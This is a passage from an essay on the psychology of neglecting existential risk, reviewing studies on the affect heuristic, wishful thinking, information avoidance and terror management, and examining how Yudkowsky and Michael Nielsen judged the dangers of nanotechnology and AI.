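In their other, more informative experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated three technologies, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text dealt only with risks or only with benefits. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text hadn't mentioned benefits. Texts that praised a technology's benefits likewise tended to lower its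 judged risk. But the texts shifted the rating they addressed as intended only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and didn't change in the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not discuss.

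| Text about the technology | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Its benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Its risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Its risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. The exception was that reading that a technology is useless did not make people think it more dangerous, perhaps because they know societies usually ban things that are both useless and dangerous. Reading about risks produced the largest change, which suggests that people who fear a technology may underrate its benefits at least as much as enthusiasts underrate its dangers.

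Neither team showed that feelings produced the effect. Some participants may have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and others may have reasoned that a technology society depends on must be reasonably safe. Efendic and colleagues found a stronger link between risk and benefit ratings among people in a more pleasant mood, which hints that feelings play a part, but they measured moods rather than assigning them.

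The affect heuristic fits only part of Yudkowsky's story. It would lead an enthusiast who considers a danger to judge it small. But Yudkowsky overlooked the danger of nanotechnology while nobody was discussing it, and judged it very large once he was arguing about it. His attitude to AI fits better. After the debate, he treated AI, the technology he most wanted to build, mainly as the remedy for that danger, and gave much less thought to the danger AI itself might pose.

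### Whether hope changes estimates

The evidence that hoping for something makes people expect it is weak. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments in which researchers made people want an outcome they couldn't control, usually by attaching money or points to it. In a typical experiment, people learn what share of a deck of cards is marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They then say whether they expect to draw one.

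In these games people were more likely to predict a marked card if it would win them something. The average effect was equivalent to predicting it about 60% of the time instead of 40%. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes or no, what people wanted made almost no difference, with an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. Five experiments in more lifelike settings, most of them about contests, had an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small, and their results varied widely.

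This is a serious objection to the idea that emotional attachment to expected benefits leads people to neglect existential risk, because an estimate of that risk is a probability. If a prize doesn't change people's probability estimates, hope for a wonderful technology may not either.

Everyday examples of wishful thinking are less convincing than they look. In the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, as did 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters for their own candidate. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, point out that what people know about a candidate can affect both their preference and their prediction, and that some people switch to the side they think is winning. Experiments can also mislead. In one, people rated a football team's chances in a World Cup match higher if a win would earn them money, but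 they did much the same when the experimenters offered no money and merely singled the team out on the questionnaire.

Krizan and Windschitl find it unsatisfying to say that a few dollars is too weak an incentive, since equally small sums were enough to change people's yes-or-no predictions. They suspect that people assess the evidence fairly and then, when a prediction feels like a guess, guess the outcome they want. Experiments with trivia questions support this, because a reward for one of the answers changed people's choices only when the questions were extremely difficult. Later, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues assigned students to the blue or yellow team in races between toy cars. The students tended to predict wins for their own team, and they did so more when the two cars looked equally fast.

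Stronger feelings may still have a different effect. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict every game of the 2008 season and paid them small amounts for accuracy. The 386 fans who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks picked their favourite team to win about 69% of the time, though those teams won only half their games. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans got better at telling which games their team was likely to win, but they stayed too hopeful overall. The bias remained after Massey and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the teams and how well the fans knew them.

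The football study shows that experience doesn't necessarily cure optimism. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the fans were predicting which team would win, and Krizan and Windschitl had already found wishful thinking in such predictions. The fans also chose their own teams, so part of the result could be due to some difference between loyal fans and other people.

Merely belonging to a group can shift people's probability estimates, even without a long history of loyalty. In two experiments that Krizan and Windschitl review, Paul Price put people on arbitrary teams for a darts contest and asked for the probability that each player would beat an opponent. People rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. But Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment with a trivia contest found no overall effect. People were too optimistic about their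 teammate on easy subjects such as fast food, and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music.

People have stronger loyalties in politics, but researchers have less control over other causes. Krizan and Windschitl mention a study that followed voters through the 2008 presidential campaign and found that preferences affected later expectations more than the reverse, especially among people who identified strongly with their party. According to *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times*, nine in ten American voters now expect their candidate to win, many more than two decades ago, probably in part because of hostility to the other party. *Group Identity and Belief Formation* reports online experiments on the 2020 election in which people started with beliefs that favoured their own side and avoided the other side's sources of information. The young Yudkowsky divided the world into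 scientists and their enemies, which looks more like this partisanship than like hoping for a winning card.

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes about the draw of a card or the result of an election because they will soon find out whether they were right, and don't want to be embarrassed or disappointed. Someone who wrongly predicts that humanity will survive never has to face the result, so wishful thinking about extinction could be worse than the laboratory figures suggest, although nobody has tested this.

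A hoped-for gain probably does little by itself to change a carefully stated probability. The case is stronger for liking and group loyalty, and experiments that threaten people with a shock or a loss have found clearer wishful thinking than those that offer a prize. Hope may also change people's plans without changing the probabilities they state. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still make a yes-or-no guess that it won't happen and plan accordingly.

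### The track-record argument for technology

Enthusiasts may have a reason to be suspicious of new warnings about technology, and we should consider it before concluding that they are emotionally attached to the expected benefits. They would argue that most past fears about technology were wrong, that a new warning is probably wrong too, and that excessive caution causes deaths nobody notices.

The claim about past fears has a lot of truth in it. People once opposed anaesthetics during childbirth. Nielsen grew up worrying about acid rain, overpopulation, dwindling oil and the hole in the ozone layer, and many of his teachers thought such problems might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. In his twenties he realised that many of the predictions had not come true. He now thinks pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one.

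But a predicted disaster sometimes doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. Governments dealt with the ozone hole by treaty, and they might not have done so without the warnings. Similarly, Nielsen says that a sufficiently strong argument for an existential risk will probably lead people to avert it. A simple count of failed predictions therefore makes warnings look less reliable than they were.

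Caution also does harm. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where regulators had not approved the drug. Those children are easier to picture than someone who dies waiting for a good drug. The estimate that Yudkowsky cites implies that slow approval causes at least 4 to 24 times as many casualties as it prevents. If that is right, it is a strong reason to speed up drug approval, but no reason to think that any particular warning is false.

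The argument's main mistake is to assume that warnings of extinction are like other warnings. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and that each technology has a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation that develops it. About 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>) survive all ten. Historians in each of the roughly 350 surviving civilisations find that all ten warnings of extinction came to nothing. If the chance had been only 0.1% per technology, about 990 civilisations would have survived, and their historians would have found the same thing. Survivors will see an unbroken record of survival whether the risks they ran were large or small.

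Philosophers disagree about whether survival still provides some evidence of safety. Those who think it does argue that more civilisations survive when the risk is low. Even if they are wrong, history can provide other evidence, because disasters short of extinction and narrow escapes leave survivors to record them, and a dangerous world should produce more of both. An enthusiast can reasonably cite a lack of close calls as evidence of safety, at least for technologies like those we already have.

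The enthusiast also has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that heeding a warning would delay a useful technology and cost a million lives, and would certainly prevent the disaster if the warning were true. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people now alive, heeding the warning saves lives on average whenever its probability of being true is higher than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

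Someone could therefore think that 99 out of 100 such warnings are false and still have good reason to act on them. But if the delay would lead to 800 million deaths, perhaps because the technology would cure most diseases, the threshold rises to 10%. Large benefits are a legitimate reason to accept more risk, but they aren't evidence that the risk is small.

### Attachment or track record?

Asking people about technologies they dislike can help reveal why they give a low estimate of a risk. Someone who relies on the track record of past warnings should also be suspicious of warnings about those technologies. If they laugh at warnings about AI but readily believe similar ones about genetically modified crops, and can't point to a relevant difference, their estimate is probably low partly because they like AI.

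We could also tell them something new about the technology's benefits. If they learn that it will be more useful than they thought and then lower their estimate of the danger, the track record can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed. Telling them that the benefits are smaller is a less useful test. Their estimate might not change even if they are attached to the benefits, since Efendic and colleagues found that low benefits didn't change people's estimates in general.

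The argument about survivors offers another test. Someone who really relies on the track record should either become less confident after hearing the argument or explain what is wrong with it. If they immediately give an unrelated reason for the same low estimate, the track record may never have mattered much to them. This is only weak evidence, because people often have several independent reasons for a belief.

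AI researchers might be less worried about AI than outsiders because they have become attached to their work, but people who weren't worried in the first place were also more likely to enter the field. Comparing the two groups doesn't separate these explanations. Tracking one person's risk estimates over many years would help more, especially if their job changed during that time but the evidence about the risk didn't.

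Nielsen's crisis shows how hard these questions are even for the person concerned. In the second half of the 2010s he began to doubt that he should have worked on AI, and considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and taking down his online book about neural networks. He came to believe that science will probably discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage, and that AI far more capable than people will speed up their discovery.

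While writing his essay, he found an argument for going back into AI. If AI becomes the main source of new ideas, it will also become the main source of ideas for keeping people safe, so perhaps he had a duty to help build it. The work would have been enjoyable and well paid. He writes that he "desperately wanted that to be the conclusion" and briefly half-convinced himself. He eventually decided not to work for the companies building such systems unless they make major sacrifices for safety, because he thought it wrong to work on technologies that could plausibly kill people indiscriminately.

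As far as his essay shows, Nielsen's attachment affected his plans more than his estimate of the danger. He nearly accepted a reason to join in while still believing that the danger was real. About eighteen months earlier his instinct had been to slow AI down, but by the end he had more sympathy for developing AI and safety measures together. What he wanted, the arguments he had read, or both may have caused this change. His decision to give up money and status is some evidence against the influence of what he wanted. His case can't tell us how common such struggles are, because people who give in to an attachment without noticing don't have a struggle to report.

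Nielsen is also reluctant to attribute other people's views to attachment. He mentions that the programmer John Carmack refused to consider whether recipes for ruin might exist. Nielsen wondered whether this was motivated reasoning, but he considers Carmack too thoughtful and honest for that to be likely. He thinks experts in different fields acquire different intuitions over thousands of hours of training. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a feel for how much undiscovered power the physical world may contain, and that economists usually don't. Training could produce low concern without any attachment, but people usually grow fond of a subject while learning it, so it will often be hard to tell which has shaped their judgement.

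## Flinching from the thought of extinction

Yudkowsky's other explanation for overlooking the danger was that he had flinched from the thought of human extinction. To flinch from a thought is to turn one's attention away from it because one expects, consciously or not, that it will hurt. For example, a person might see a letter from the bank, feel their stomach drop slightly, and then find themselves tidying the kitchen. Attachment to benefits lowers a person's estimate of a danger, but someone who flinches may never make an estimate, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that he had never seen the danger at all.

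Forgetting, boredom and a sensible decision to leave a subject alone can all look like flinching. Someone who has forgotten to open a letter will open it when a friend mentions it, while someone who is flinching will probably change the subject. A bored person's attention wanders too, but it would wander just as quickly from a dull letter that contained good news.

A considered choice not to dwell on something comes after thinking about it. A patient may hear her diagnosis, agree on a treatment, make a will, and then ask her family not to discuss the illness at dinner. She can explain her decision and knows which new symptom would make her reconsider. She isn't neglecting the illness, because she has already taken it fully into account in her plans. Someone who flinches from the same diagnosis plans as if they were healthy, without ever having decided to.

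### Why a thought can be its own punishment

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggests a mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely. Someone mauled by lions on a trip to lion country should become less keen on such trips. But the same rule would be disastrous for eyesight, because recognising a lion is also unpleasant, and a visual system that learned this way would stop recognising lions. Alexander therefore supposes that rewards and punishments train our behaviour but mostly don't train our perception.

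The trouble comes with actions meant to find something out. Someone who notices a large yellowish blob at the edge of their vision may see something horrible if they turn to look, but most people would still look. People who suspect they are behind on their taxes, however, often put off opening the program that would tell them. Alexander guesses that thinking about something as unnatural as taxes is partly open to this kind of training. If it were completely open, people could learn to believe their taxes were done, and no letter from the authorities could persuade them otherwise. If it were only 5% open, that might be enough to teach them not to check.

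Alexander credits the writer Roko Mijic with the term "ugh field" for a subject that people have learned to avoid because thinking about it has been unpleasant.

A simplified calculation shows how the reluctance can spread. Suppose reading the amount on an overdue bill feels like −10, while seeing the envelope and opening it both start at 0. With each new bill, the person's feeling about each step moves halfway towards their previous feeling about the step after it.

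| | Seeing the envelope | Opening it | Reading the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any bill | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| After one bill | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| After two bills | −2.5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| After three bills | −5 | −8.75 | −10 |

By the third bill, seeing the envelope is as unpleasant as opening one was after the first. The person now has a motive to look away before learning anything about the bill.

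Seth Herd applies the same idea to arguments. When someone meets evidence against a belief they value, they may have to admit a mistake and rethink everything that depends on it. Expecting this is unpleasant, so they start thinking about something else before reaching the conclusion. Herd believes a glimpse of the argument can be enough to make them do this. He realised he had been putting off his own article about bias because he was afraid of writing it badly.

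This account is plausible, but Alexander calls part of it speculative. It doesn't predict when people will look away from a danger and when they will look at it. (Perhaps people turn towards the lion because they will know within a second and can then run.) It also doesn't easily explain worriers, who find a danger painful to think about but can't stop. And it fits extinction less well than unpaid bills. Someone who has never thought about extinction has had no chance to learn that the thought is painful, unless the reluctance has spread from a related subject such as nuclear war or their own death.

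### Experiments with shocks and losses

The best experimental evidence that fear can distort belief comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants looked at a pattern on a screen and said which of two kinds it was, for example stripes tilted left or right. They knew that one kind was threatening, which in the first four experiments meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds.

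The participants' answers had no effect on the shock or loss, but a correct answer could earn a bonus, so they did best by reporting what they saw. Engelmann and colleagues switched which kind of pattern was threatening between sets, so that a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
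|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one striped patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Judge whether more dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Judge the tilt of one striped patch | Certain loss of £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Judge the tilt of one striped patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | −5 |

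Participants in the first four experiments correctly identified, on average, 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by nearly a third (8.3 of 28.1 percentage points). They seem to have believed their answers. In the shock experiment, participants also rated their confidence, under rules that made honest ratings the most profitable, and these ratings were biased by about as much as their answers.

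Carelessness caused by fear cannot fully explain these results. To test that explanation, two of the experiments included neutral rounds in which nobody could lose money. People did worse on threatening patterns than in the neutral rounds, which carelessness could explain, but they also did better on safe patterns, which it could not. The gap also does not seem to come from participants believing, despite the instructions, that they could prevent a loss by giving the safe answer. Of those whom Engelmann and colleagues asked, 81% knew that their answers made no difference, and these people had an average gap of 8.3 points, much like everyone else's.

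Wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was less clear. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. It also grew with difficulty in the next three experiments.

Paying people more to be right mostly failed to help. Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus 20-fold in the first experiment (from €1 to €20), 80-fold in the second and 200-fold in the third, without reducing wishful thinking. When the bonus was large, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. In the second experiment, people trying for the £8 bonus identified 60.3% of threatening patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns in the neutral rounds. If this difference was due to wishful thinking, it cost them 0.109 × £8, or about 87p, roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they were working.

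Extra effort could do little in those three experiments, because the patterns disappeared after a moment. The dot experiment gave people up to 40 seconds, enough time to count. The 9% who said they always counted showed little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who said they never counted. A 200-fold larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. The money seems to have helped only when it got people to collect better evidence.

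The fifth experiment tested whether losses matter more than gains. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p each time a bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time a good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those facing losses showed a gap of about 14 points, but those hoping for gains were slightly biased towards bad news. Some of them may have been hedging, since someone who correctly answers "no gain" at least collects the accuracy bonus. The result agrees with the earlier finding that hoping for a prize barely changes the probabilities people state, and suggests that dread distorts beliefs more than hope does.

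Anxiety is a likely cause, but the evidence is less direct. People reported more anxiety about losses than about gains (3.32 against 2.88 on a five-point scale), and more anxious people tended to show more wishful thinking, though the link was weak. People also differed a good deal in their bias. Those who were biased in one half of the rounds tended to be biased in the other, and some reliably expected the worst.

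These experiments show that a threat can change what people conclude, but not that people turn their attention away, because most of the experiments gave participants no time to look anywhere else. To show that, we need cases in which people could have found something out and chose not to.

### Refusing to find out

Economists call it information avoidance when people decline free, useful information because of how it might make them feel. In Malawi, for example, the economist Rebecca Thornton offered people money to collect the results of an HIV test they had already taken, and about 20% still did not collect them.

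Huntington's disease is a more extreme case. It gradually destroys control of movement and the ability to think, usually from middle age, and there is no cure. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether someone has the gene. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used records of 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined a study. Only 7% took it over about ten years.

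Cost doesn't explain this well. The laboratory charges $200–300, and counselling might double the price, but only 20% of participants called money an important reason for not testing, and only 8% mentioned time. Sixty percent said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason. Testing was only slightly more common in Canada, where people had less reason to worry about losing their insurance.

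Participants also underestimated their risk. Clinicians examined them regularly for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. Among those whose clinician was at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average participant put their own chance of having the gene at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance. Oster and colleagues found that, across participants, an extra 10 percentage points of actual risk went with less than one extra point of perceived risk.

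These beliefs seem to have affected people's lives. Those who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they didn't. People who were unsure retired at about the same rate as those who knew they didn't have it, although their uncertainty would suggest a rate somewhere in between. This was mostly true even of people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90%.

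There are other ways to read these results. Because there is no cure, refusing the test can be a considered choice. Someone may reasonably prefer twenty hopeful years to a better-timed retirement. The participants also had less evidence than the clinicians, who are trained to spot slight abnormalities in movement. Oster and colleagues made some allowance for signs that people wouldn't notice, but had to estimate its size. The disease also affects thinking, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people with few signs, who could presumably think clearly, also failed to raise their estimates. Finally, fear wasn't randomly assigned, so the study can't show that it caused the optimism.

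People with more signs of the disease were more likely to take the test. If fear of bad news were all that mattered, they should have been less likely to, because they had more reason to expect it. Oster and colleagues explain this with a model of optimal self-deception, in which the mistakes that come from a comforting belief eventually do more harm than the comfort does good.

Investors are a less dramatic example, but there is much more data on them. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) examined how often people logged in to check their savings. An investor who hears that the market has fallen can guess that their savings have fallen too, but doesn't know by how much. Karlsson and colleagues assumed that knowing hurts more than suspecting, so they predicted that people would check less often after a fall.

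In Sweden's state pension system, people checked their accounts about 9,800 times a day between 2002 and 2004, not counting visits in which they changed their investments. When the market had risen by one additional percentage point over its average for the previous four days, they checked 120 to 140 more times, an increase of just over 1%. At Vanguard, a large American investment company, the same rise came with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or roughly 5% above the daily average of about 417,000.

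The effects are modest, and because the figures are daily totals, they can't show that any particular person looked away. People may also log in after a rise because they enjoy the good news, without avoiding anything after a fall. Or they might check their accounts because they want to buy shares, and their buying might push prices up. Karlsson and colleagues found little sign of this. After they adjusted for trading, checks in Sweden still rose and fell with the market (a correlation of 0.35), while trades adjusted for checks hardly did (0.04).

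Later research on individual investors has given mixed results. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which investors again paid more attention after gains, and less when the market seemed likely to become turbulent. Investors with larger balances were more inclined to look selectively. But Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that active online investors checked more often after falls as well as after rises. Perhaps frequent traders need bad news for their next decision, unlike people saving for a distant retirement. Existential risk is more like retirement saving, since most people have no immediate decision to make about it.

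### Whether death is special

The thought of extinction includes the thought of one's own death, and some psychologists believe that people have special defences against that. According to terror management theory, the knowledge that they will die would overwhelm people if they had no protection from it. They protect themselves by holding more tightly to things that seem to outlast them, such as their country or religion. If this is right, a warning about extinction might make people more patriotic or devout instead of more careful.

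In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some American participants to reflect on their own death. Those participants then favored the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than other participants did. Hundreds of similar experiments followed, and a 2010 review of them reported a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations.

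*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published description. The rest followed a procedure the team had developed with several of the original researchers and other specialists. Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories it was 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to zero and could easily be due to chance.

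The timing may have mattered, because the team collected its data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original researchers had said they would not run a study of American patriotism then. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that when statisticians reanalysed the data in many ways, most analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States. We should not rely on the claim that reminders of death make people defend their culture.

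People could still avoid thinking about death without becoming more patriotic. A common version of terror management theory predicts that people who have just read or written about death push the subject out of their minds, and that thoughts of death come back only after a delay. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 people in 11 countries. Reminders did bring death-related thoughts to mind, but they were more effective without a delay. That is the opposite of what we would expect if people flinched as soon as they met the subject.

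Brain recordings also provide some evidence. When someone sees the same image several times and then a different one, their brain normally produces a brief response to the change. Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues measured this response in *Prediction-based neural mechanisms for shielding the self from existential threat* (2019). Participants saw either their own face or a stranger's several times, and then a blend of the two. A word above the faces was either about death or merely unpleasant. The response appeared about a quarter of a second after the change in every combination except when people saw their own face with a word about death, where it was undetectable.

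Dor-Ziderman interprets the result to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to other people. In Live Science's *Your Brain 'Shields' Itself from the Existential Threat of Death*, he suggests that something in the brain cannot understand "the idea of ending, of nothing, of complete annihilation". This goes far beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that the brain reacts differently to a change in a face when a particular word is on the screen. It doesn't test whether people can understand death or plan for it.

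Later experiments make the result harder to interpret. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) reports that experienced meditators did produce the missing response, which suggests that the avoidance isn't fixed, although the meditators might have been unusual before they took up meditation. Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, tested 50 experienced users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink. They reported less fear of death than either the meditators or the general population, but their brains showed the same apparent denial as the general population's.

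Among the ayahuasca users, those with more of this supposed denial were less accepting of death and more satisfied with their lives, but not detectably more or less afraid of dying. Someone's calm about death may therefore be a poor guide to whether their brain shows this response. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues describe these correlations as exploratory, and a sample of 50 is too small to settle the matter.

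Even if people do have a defence against the thought of their own death, it might not protect them from the thought of extinction. If they find it easy to accept that others will die, they might be able to think quite clearly about the death of everyone else. Their mistake would be to exclude themselves and perhaps their families.

### The paradox of self-deception

It is hard to see how Yudkowsky could have flinched from a thought that, by his own account, he had never had. A driver normally has to see an obstacle to steer around it. Likewise, someone who avoids the thought of extinction must apparently have recognised it already, yet recognising it is what they are supposed to have avoided.

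Philosophers discuss this problem as the paradox of self-deception. Someone who lies to a friend knows the truth and keeps the friend from knowing it. If self-deception works the same way, one person must both know the truth and not know it. It's also hard to see how self-deception could succeed, because a person who knows they are trying to fool themselves should see through the attempt.

The philosopher Alfred Mele replies that most self-deception isn't like lying to someone else. A person can end up with a comforting false belief by searching for evidence and judging it in a biased way, without ever having believed the truth. In one of his examples, a man hopes that a journal rejected his article by mistake, so he looks for misunderstandings in the referees' comments, finds one, and concludes that the referees were wrong. Their criticisms were fair, but he never believed that they were.

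Mele's reply could also explain how Yudkowsky missed the danger of nanotechnology. A boy who loves reading about space colonies may spend ten years choosing books about them and never meet a good argument that technology could end the human race. He doesn't have to hide anything from himself. But this is closer to attachment than to flinching, because he is following what he enjoys.

A real flinch needs some warning sign, but the sign can be much vaguer than the thing the person avoids. Some of Karlsson's investors stayed away from their accounts because they knew the market had fallen. They didn't need to know their balances. Similarly, a reader who puts down an article at the word "extinction" may have no idea what it says. The reinforcement-learning account also requires only a cue that has become unpleasant. So flinching requires a suspicion but not hidden knowledge, which mostly resolves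 the paradox.

Engelmann and colleagues ran into a version of the problem in their own theory. In their first mathematical model, a person forms an accurate belief and then replaces it with a more comfortable one, weighing the comfort against the harm of being wrong. This person has to know the truth to decide how far to depart from it. If people did this, a 200-fold larger bonus should have made them more accurate, but it mostly didn't. Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, and not at all beyond it. They suggest that the process is close to automatic, and an automatic bias doesn't need a part of the mind that knows the truth and decides what to conceal.

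Critics of Mele, among them the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, ask why people deceive themselves about some things and not about others that they want just as much. Most people would like to be rich, but few believe they are. If an ordinary wish were enough to bias a search for evidence, we should see much more self-deception than we do. Mele answers that people are also sensitive to the consequences of a mistake, and someone who wrongly thinks they are rich will soon be in trouble. The bonus experiments count against this answer, because raising the cost of a mistake made so little difference. The clarity of the evidence may be a better explanation, since a forecast about the next hundred years is far more open to interpretation than a bank balance.

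### From mild shocks to extinction

Fear could distort people's beliefs about existential risk more than it did in the laboratory, because the evidence is far more ambiguous than a tilted pattern. People also can't settle the question by working harder, the way the participants who counted dots could. If they read more, they will mostly find more arguments and estimates that they can accept or reject.

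How bad an outcome would be is a poor guide to how much people distort their beliefs about it. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people's average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the gap in accuracy grew by only about 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. So we can't assume that people greatly distort their beliefs about extinction just because it would be so bad. Engelmann and colleagues also warn that their effect sizes are unlikely to predict what happens in any particular situation outside the laboratory.

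The bigger difference is in how much fear people feel. Although Engelmann and colleagues call the shocks mild, they adjusted them until each person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10, and the participants knew that one might come within eight seconds. Few people feel anything like this about a catastrophe that might happen in thirty years. Engelmann and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how the length of the wait affects the bias, and whether people would be less biased if they could pay to prevent the harm. If anxiety drives the bias, it should not affect people who feel no anxiety about extinction, and Yudkowsky has himself remarked that people flinch only from fears that are real to them.

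*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives a small hint about more distant dangers. It found no correlation between participants' wishful thinking in the experiments and how much they worried about climate change. If the same tendency made people play down both shocks and global dangers, we might expect the most biased participants to worry least about the climate. But people prone to anxiety may both worry more and deceive themselves more, and these effects could cancel out.

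Flinching probably explains some neglect among people who already find the thought of extinction frightening. They are the most likely to skip an article or change the subject, and they may have only a vague idea of what they are avoiding. Flinching is a weaker explanation for neglect by someone who has never felt any dread.

It is hard to say which of these descriptions fits Yudkowsky in 1997, when he could already joke about extinction. If he flinched, he may have done so after noticing the danger and before it could affect his plans.

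## Knowing about a danger without feeling it

Someone can sincerely agree that a technology might end humanity and feel nothing about it. They might put the chance at 5% and mean it, yet plan the next forty years as if it were zero. They aren't avoiding the thought, because it doesn't distress them. If extinction comes up at dinner, a person who finds it distressing will probably change the subject, while someone to whom it doesn't seem real may enjoy the conversation.

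A person can feel nothing about a danger without being at fault. They neglect it only if their plans also leave it out when, by their own estimate and values, those plans should account for it.

### The indestructible future

Yudkowsky eventually decided that he had spent years knowing about a danger without feeling it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he compares himself to teenagers who don't bother with seat belts. They would admit that a crash could kill them, but they don't really believe it is allowed to happen. He always wore his seat belt because he understood that he could die, but he thought the future of humanity, which he valued far more than his life, was indestructible.

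He kept this assumption even after accepting several points that should have made him drop it. After he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still believed that if people survived long enough to build an AI smarter than themselves, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Later he accepted that someone would have to design such an AI carefully to make it safe, but he didn't emotionally believe that he might fail. He dates the change to late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done.

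The later diagnosis conflicts with the one he made around 1998, that he had flinched from the thought of extinction. By his own account, people flinch only from fears that are real to them, so he couldn't have flinched from extinction if it wasn't real to him. He published both diagnoses in 2008 and doesn't discuss the conflict.

The later diagnosis seems to fit the evidence better. A seventeen-year-old who jokes about listing ten ways to destroy all human life doesn't sound pained by the idea. If the danger had no emotional force for him, that would also help explain why he could notice it without changing his plans. But people joke about things that frighten them, and both diagnoses depend on his memory.

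He also thinks that in about 2001 he was flinching mostly from having to say he wasn't ready to start writing code, rather than from extinction. Among people who hoped to build human-level AI, anyone who said this lost a lot of status. He had absorbed their attitude, and the embarrassment felt real to him in a way that extinction didn't.

Yudkowsky suspects the same of other AI researchers. They can picture the headline announcing that a rival got there first, and company founders know they can run out of money. So when they say that careless competitors would overtake anyone who slowed down for safety, he thinks they fear the competitors much more than making a fatal mistake themselves. He concedes that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. The argument about competitors could also be correct whatever the researchers fear. But if he is right, people can neglect an existential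 risk without any aversion to thinking about it, because they feel smaller and more familiar fears more strongly.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

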